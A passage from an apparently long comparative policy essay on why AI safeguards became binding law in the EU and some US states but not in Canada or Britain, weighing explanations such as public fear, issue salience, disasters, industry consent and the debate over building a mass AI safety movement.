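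| Question | General-purpose model rules | Bans and openness rules | High-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in statute? | Yes, and directly binding in all 27 countries | Yes | Yes, but not yet in application |
| Does an independent body have powers? | Yes, the Commission can demand information, test models, recall them and fine developers | Yes, shared between the AI Office and national authorities | Yes, mostly national authorities once the rules apply |
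| Does that body have money and staff? | Yes, but few specialists for the task | Varies by country | Varies by country, and some authorities were set up late |
| Has it survived a change of government or attempted repeal? | Yes, the 2024 European elections and the omnibus | Yes, and the omnibus added new bans | Only after a delay and some weakening |
| Has anyone used it? | Yes, for information requests, but no fine or recall | Enforcement began in August 2026, and the newest bans apply from December | No |

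The rules on general-purpose models do better on these questions than anything in Canada, Britain or the United States that deals with the same danger. Repealing them would take a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the Parliament and the support of most national governments. Yet the EU can evidently amend the Act quickly when all three institutions want to. The omnibus went from proposal to law in eight months, while the original Act took more than three years.

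The high-risk rules are more vulnerable to another delay. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies could repeat the argument that worked in 2025, and legislators will have a precedent for accepting it. The next European elections are in mid-2029. The rules for hiring and credit are now due to apply 18 months before then, and the rules for AI in products only ten months before.

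## What explains the difference

Canadians are the most nervous about AI of the publics in the six cases, and Canada has no binding AI law. Germans are much less nervous, yet EU officials can take a dangerous model off the German market. The table lists the level of fear in each case, the outcome and the answers to the five questions. The fear column shows the share of people in Ipsos' 2026 survey who said AI products make them nervous. Ipsos polls whole countries, so the three American cases share one figure.

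| Case and main AI safeguard | Nervous | Outcome | In statute? | Independent powers? | Money and staff? | Survived? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | 67% | Advice, with two bills in Parliament | No | No | Yes | Yes | For research only |
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | 62% | Voluntary testing | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US federal government: CAISI | 64% | Voluntary testing and promises | No | No | Yes, year by year | Yes | Yes |
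| US towns: Ohio charter bans | 64% | Some data centres stopped | Yes | Over buildings only | Ordinary city staff | Not tested | Yes |
| US states: California's SB 53 | 64% | Duties to publish plans and report incidents | Yes | Fines only | Existing agencies | Yes, so far | No public fine |
| European Union: general-purpose model rules | 41% in Germany, 49% in France | Power to test, fine and recall | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few specialists | Yes | Information requests only |

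Each row covers the safeguard that bears most directly on AI or its infrastructure, so the table leaves out older laws such as Britain's Online Safety Act. It also shows no case of a country using less AI, because countries where people are nervous about AI do not use it less than countries where people are calm. However, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported that 42 per cent of 2,055 British adults deliberately limited their own use, mainly because of concerns about privacy and security. Britons still use AI more than Germans do, so many of these people have presumably cut down rather than stopped.

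### How strongly people feel

Canada is the strongest evidence against the idea that stronger fear produces stronger safeguards. California is also evidence against it, because the public there was about equally worried when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and when he signed SB 53.

Public opinion and policy may still be connected in a less obvious way. The political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka compare the public to a thermostat. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), they explain that people want more spending when it falls and less when it rises. Wlezien's model is R = P* − P, where P* is how much policy the public wants, P is how much it has, and R is its answer when a pollster asks whether the government should do more or less.

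Most polls on AI rules measure something like R, which depends on existing policy as well as fear. Two equally frightened publics would therefore give different answers if only one already had a law. The model also implies that a weak law could reduce demand for a strong one if people thought the weak law was working.

British polling fits the model. The share of people who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose between the Ada Lovelace Institute's last two surveys, while Britain passed no general AI law. But AI also spread quickly in those years, which could explain the rise on its own.

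The thermostat works only if people notice what their government does. Soroka (2017) stressed that they need clear information about policy changes, and that the division of power between national and state governments especially affects how clear that information is. Americans who hear that California regulates AI companies, that Trump opposes regulation and that the companies have promised to act responsibly can hardly tell how much regulation there is.

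### How much attention they pay

Soroka and Wlezien compared the United States, Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* and concluded that representative government works surprisingly well, but that its response to public opinion varies with the salience of the issue. AI has had low salience in all three countries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues drew on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including Britain and the United States. Respondents ranked AI low among their concerns, below war, unemployment, the climate and other issues.

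The political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2012) wrote in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, "Business power goes down as political salience goes up". Companies know more than officials about technical rules, have easy access to ministers and often supply the members of expert committees. Politicians can defer to them with little political risk while voters are focused on other issues. The blog post *Quiet politics* (2011) illustrates the theory with Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Conflicts of interest in accounting had been a dull subject until the scandal, which largely ended managers' quiet influence over it.

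This theory describes the later stages of several AI laws well. Few voters were watching when California's SB 53 lost a requirement for outside audits in late amendments, New York's governor cut the RAISE Act's fines after it had passed, and the EU postponed its rules on hiring software. The theory also fits the data-centre votes, where residents cared a great deal and the industry lost nearly every time. Politicians well beyond those towns responded too. According to Time (2026), members of both parties, including Trump, called for technology companies to pay their fair share of utility costs.

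However, California, New York, Illinois and the EU passed AI laws despite low salience. Low salience seems to better explain how much companies could weaken a safeguard than whether a government passed one.

Business can also win when the public is paying attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) gives the example of a Swiss inheritance tax, which voters rejected after business associations stayed united and persuaded the public that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. The California Chamber of Commerce tried a similar argument about small startups in its poll on SB 1047. The American record is also mixed. A study by Mark A. Smith, cited in American Affairs, covered more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

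### Whether something goes wrong

A disaster can draw public attention to an issue overnight, but its political effects vary. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. The Three Mile Island accident had less concrete results, which Birkland attributed to its intangible effects and to a debate that was already highly polarised.

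AI incidents divide along similar lines. The Grok scandal produced identifiable victims, and both Britain and the EU acted against sexual deepfakes afterwards. Canada added strict duties for chatbots to its online-safety plans in response to Tumbler Ridge. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody and was hard to picture. It led to investigations and lawsuits under existing laws and to new bills in Congress, but no new American statute on frontier models had passed by early December 2026.

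The three state laws and the EU's AI Act are evidence against focusing events as a general explanation, because legislators passed all of them before the hack. An event also doesn't supply the content of a law. Canada could respond to Tumbler Ridge within months partly because officials had already drafted an online-harms bill. In a later paper, Birkland called his original theory "rather mechanistic" because it implied that an event makes governments learn about the underlying problem.

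### Whether people trust the regulator

Trust in government fits the table slightly better than fear of AI does. In Ipsos' 2025 survey, Germans and, narrowly, the French were more likely than Canadians, Britons or Americans to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. But trust was lowest in the United States, where states still passed three laws on the largest AI developers.

Focus groups suggest that people can distrust regulators and still support rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to messages on AI risk. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy but grudgingly accepted particular rules, such as compulsory incident reports or a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, which they preferred to the general idea of "more regulation." Liberals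 worried that companies would flout the rules or that officials would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked "Who's regulating the regulators?" This suggests that legislators can do more about distrust by proposing specific rules than by asking people to trust regulators.

### Specific demands and organised groups

Ohio's proposed 25-megawatt limits show the advantage of a specific demand. A resident can understand them in a minute, and an official can check whether a building exceeds them. By contrast, Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) failed partly because it was unclear whom it covered.

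Specific proposals do not always become law. In Britain, Labour's manifesto promised rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the party never introduced them. California's SB 1047 was also specific, and it was vetoed. The EU's original proposal was much broader, covering uses of AI from toys to welfare benefits, and it became law.

Organised campaigners matter because somebody has to turn public worry into a specific proposal. Encode and two other groups sponsored SB 53, and in Ohio a few hundred signatures were enough to force a vote. But Encode and the campaign behind SB 1047 could not prevent its veto. Britain again fits the explanation badly, because ControlAI has persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures, yet the government has still not introduced a bill. In Brussels the work came mainly from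 officials, since the Commission wrote its proposal before there was much public campaigning on AI.

### Consent from the industry

Industry acceptance explains the outcomes of the two California bills better than public opinion does. Most of the industry fought the stronger bill, while some leading developers accepted the weaker one that followed.

The towns are the clearest exception, since their voters opposed some of the richest companies in the world. The EU is a partial exception. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the penalties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to help their own AI firms, but failed. Industry consent is not enough either. Several leading developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, but Congress had passed nothing on frontier models by early December.

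Culpepper's later work helps explain this last case. Business is most influential when it is united, and American business is increasingly divided. In AI, Anthropic paid for a campaign in favour of safeguards, while OpenAI's backers paid for one against state rules. A divided industry cannot easily block a law or get one passed, because politicians who want to please business receive conflicting requests.

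### Existing offices, veto points and the calendar

A government that already has a suitable agency can act sooner. American towns had zoning boards, and Britain had police to enforce its deepfake ban and Ofcom to handle chatbots that search the web. The EU had decades of experience with the CE mark for products, but its rules on general-purpose models, which do best on the five questions, fitted that system badly and needed a new AI Office.

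Putting the wrong existing office in charge can also hold policy back. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains what Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who may take part in deciding it. In Canada, the ministers responsible for AI were also responsible for helping industry grow, and they defined public distrust as a problem for adoption. But the European Commission has the same two responsibilities, and it proposed a law with real penalties.

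Veto points, the people or bodies whose agreement a law needs, explain a good deal about Congress, where most bills need 60 senators and the president's signature, but almost nothing about Britain, where a government with a large majority did not introduce its bill. The EU has many more veto points, with 27 governments and an elected Parliament, but it passed its law in just over three years. The legislative calendar matters mainly for bills that are already late, as AIDA was when Canada's Parliament was prorogued.

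The legal default, meaning what a company may do if nobody acts, seems to matter more than the number of veto points. A company needs permission to build a data centre, so every delay and disagreement helps its opponents, whereas delay helps a company releasing an AI model in Britain, Canada or the United States, because it needs no permission there. This also explains why opponents of data centres have achieved so much with so little money. It does not explain why California or the EU managed to change a default that favoured companies.

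### Losing investment or angering Washington

Governments depend on companies that can invest elsewhere, and this gives those companies what political scientists call structural power. Culpepper discusses research on Ireland, where every government has had to consider the demands of Silicon Valley firms, and on Hungary, which built its growth on German car makers. Hungary also shows the limits of that power. Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept courting the car companies, because growth depended on their factories.

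British policy on AI follows the same pattern. Britain has banned sexual deepfakes but has no law on the frontier developers that ministers hope will invest. Ministers' worry about losing investment and access to the newest models probably best explains why Britain has no such law, since the government had a majority, public support, a manifesto pledge and an expert institute.

Economic pressure does not always stop governments from regulating AI. The main evidence is California, which has more AI companies to lose than any other government but still passed a law, though a weaker one than it first considered. The EU has kept its rules for American developers despite tariff threats from Washington.

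### What the stronger cases have in common

In each case that ended in a statute, someone had a finished text and a way to force a decision on it. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, Wiener could put a bill before California's legislature, and Ohio's residents could petition for a vote. Canada's government could introduce AIDA, but the text was unfinished. Britain's government had a majority but never published a text. Congress now has several good texts, but their sponsors cannot force a vote on them.

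SB 1047 does not fit this pattern, because both houses passed a finished text. The governor could still veto it, so companies had to persuade only him. Industry consent therefore seems to matter most where one person can stop a law. New York's governor had the same power, and she made her signature conditional on a weaker RAISE Act.

### Why some laws last

Passing a law doesn't guarantee its survival. Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and create new interests that support it. Patashnik and Weaver (2020) distinguish policies that reinforce themselves from policies that undermine themselves in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, using Barack Obama's health-care law as their example. A policy reinforces itself when the people who benefit know it and organise to defend it, or when companies have invested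 in complying and want their rivals to do the same. It undermines itself when its costs are obvious but its benefits are not.

Some of the AI safeguards already have defenders of this kind. Illinois's law will create a market for auditors, who will have a financial reason to oppose its repeal. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Trenton's residents can see for themselves whether the charter ban is working.

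Hardly anyone defended the original start date of the EU's rules on hiring software. Employers and software companies knew what compliance would cost them, but the job applicants whom the rules would have protected had never benefited from them, and most had probably never heard of them. Once the rules have applied for a few years and some rejected applicants have won cases, postponing them again should be harder. The voluntary testing institutes have survived for a different reason: they cost companies little.

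### Two older cases

American drug law after thalidomide supports the view that it matters to have a bill already written. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought prices were too high, and by June 1962 the industry's allies had gutted his bill. In July the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress unanimously passed a strengthened bill within three months. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked and get FDA approval before selling it. Previously, an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. The law left out the price provisions that had been Kefauver's original purpose. The disaster, the bill and an experienced agency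 together produced a safeguard that is still in force, despite an industry that had nearly defeated it. The law's content came more from the bill than from the disaster, since thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe.

The European pause on genetically modified crops shows how much existing law can matter. EU law already required approval before companies could sell such crops. Approvals stopped in October 1998, and the next June five countries, led by France, said they would block new ones until there were rules on labelling and tracing. They could do this without passing a new law. Nobody had shown that the crops had hurt anyone, but Europeans had stopped believing official assurances about food after the British government admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned, and several supermarkets dropped modified ingredients,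 which split the industry. The pause lasted until 2004, despite a United States complaint to the World Trade Organization. Stricter labelling rules replaced it, and European farmers still grow very few modified crops. Fear both reduced use and produced lasting safeguards, and neither strong American pressure nor the loss of research investment reversed either result.

Both cases also fit Culpepper's claim that business loses when the public is paying attention. They are weaker evidence that organised campaigning matters, because Kefauver was already in the Senate and others could use a veto on behalf of Europe's campaigners.

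### Should campaigners try to build a mass movement?

If attention weakens companies, people who want AI safeguards might try to create more of it, but they disagree about whether this would help. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who is now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued against trying in September 2025.

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that useful AI rules change as the technology does, but members of a movement commit to particular demands and may see changing them as betrayal. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable. Its members would also have no visible measure of success, such as falling road deaths, to show when they should move on. He therefore expects causes with wider appeal, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, to take over the movement.

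Leicht also thinks a movement could damage existing support. Senators voted 99 to 1 against overriding state AI laws in 2025 partly because they believed public opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors had been organising that opposition, the industry's allies could have dismissed it as fake. Careful experts might also be blamed for what the movement's worst members do. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child abuse images.

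Some of this has since happened. In spring 2026 a 20-year-old threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. According to jasmi.news, the attacker had written about extinction and had joined an online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the attack. It suggests that such violence may be a foreseeable result of warning people about catastrophe before building a broad coalition that could turn their anger into politics. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes building such a coalition through town halls, unions and churches.

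Supporters of mobilisation can point out that the quiet approach of working inside governments has a poor record. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists what experts achieved this way, but notes that Trump rescinded Biden's AI order and that the EU moved to dilute its AI Act. Supporters also argue that public hostility gives decision-makers room to act even without an organised movement. An attorney general takes less political risk in suing an unpopular company, and an employee who reports a danger can expect a better reception. Hostility may also be better at stopping things than at starting them, as the data-centre votes suggest. Jasmine Sun, who writes jasmi.news, observed that policymakers in Washington went from paralysis in February 2026 to scrambling for AI plans by late March. The timing supports the argument, though the leading models were also improving quickly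 in those weeks.

Radical protest can help moderates as well as hurt them. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, told Transformer that Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular but drew much more attention to home insulation, and that moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen, but only when the public can tell moderates from radicals, and he doubts that it could do so with AI.

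### Which messages move people

Campaigners who want to reach a wider public also disagree about what to say. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives.

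Social Change Lab reached a similar result about extinction. In its 2026 randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. Both studies found extinction the least effective message but differed on the most effective, so campaigners should be wary of relying on either ranking.

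In the first round of Engagious' focus groups, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the second round, in August, researchers instead told participants about the Hugging Face hack, which most had not heard of. Many were horrified and found the danger plausible. Warnings of extinction may therefore be unpersuasive only when they rest on forecasts. First-round participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners need not convince people of the danger first. But the groups were small, the scripts were designed to build support for safeguards, and nobody checked what participants did afterwards.

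Campaigns about AI can attract attention more easily than they can direct it, because people can watch a video or join a march without agreeing on a law. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In London, the March Against the Machines attracted hundreds of people in February 2026, compared with a few dozen at the organisers' protest a year before, according to the Tony Blair Institute.

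The six cases partly support both sides. Mass local anger produced binding rules on data centres, which supports the case for mobilisation, but the rules concern noise, water and electricity, much as Leicht would have predicted. Small expert groups produced laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, but few voters were watching, so companies could weaken the Californian and New York laws.

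Advocates of starting with everyday harms expect a narrow law to grow into a wider one. That sometimes happens, but not always. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, a tremendous political success, yet its passage did not bring the coverage for other groups that some sponsors had hoped for. A law protecting children from chatbots might likewise become very popular without ever leading to tests of frontier models.

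Events may settle part of this dispute. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht predicted fairly quiet midterms, then a period in 2027 when both parties would feel they had to act. He also thought that unemployment in one industry or region could make AI a leading issue even if national figures barely moved. In Britain, worry about AI may already be reducing support for the government. According to the survey report *UK AI Compass*, Labour has lost more than half of its 2024 voters, and those leaving are the ones most worried about AI. Those who have given up on the system are moving to Reform UK, while those who think it can be fixed are moving to the Greens, so the same fear could push British policy in very different directions.

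### How far six cases can go

Six cases are too few to separate ten explanations. Even if each explanation were either true or false of a country, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, and the cases cover at most six. The explanation based on a finished text and somebody able to force a decision also fits partly because it was drawn from these cases. The two older cases, thalidomide and modified crops, provide some check on it, but they are famous because they led to strong action. A fairer test would include scares that led to nothing.

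The cases also influenced one another. New York copied California, Illinois copied both, and SB 53 took its computing threshold from Biden's order. Britain and the EU reacted to the same Grok scandal. Most of the safeguards concern the same few American companies, which can cite one place's rule to argue against a different rule elsewhere. Counting the cases as independent evidence would exaggerate how much is known.

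All six are also rich Western places with fairly nervous publics or laws that predate the nervousness. South Korea has had a general AI law in force since January 2026, though its public was the least concerned of the 25 countries Pew surveyed. This is another reason to doubt that strong public fear is necessary for safeguards.

Several developments could still change the table. Canada's Parliament may pass Bill C-34 in 2027, the EU may open its first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January. Canada has the most nervous public and one of the weakest safeguards in the table. If its bill passes and the new commission uses its powers, Canada would have one of the stronger safeguards, though the law would still not require anyone to test a frontier model.
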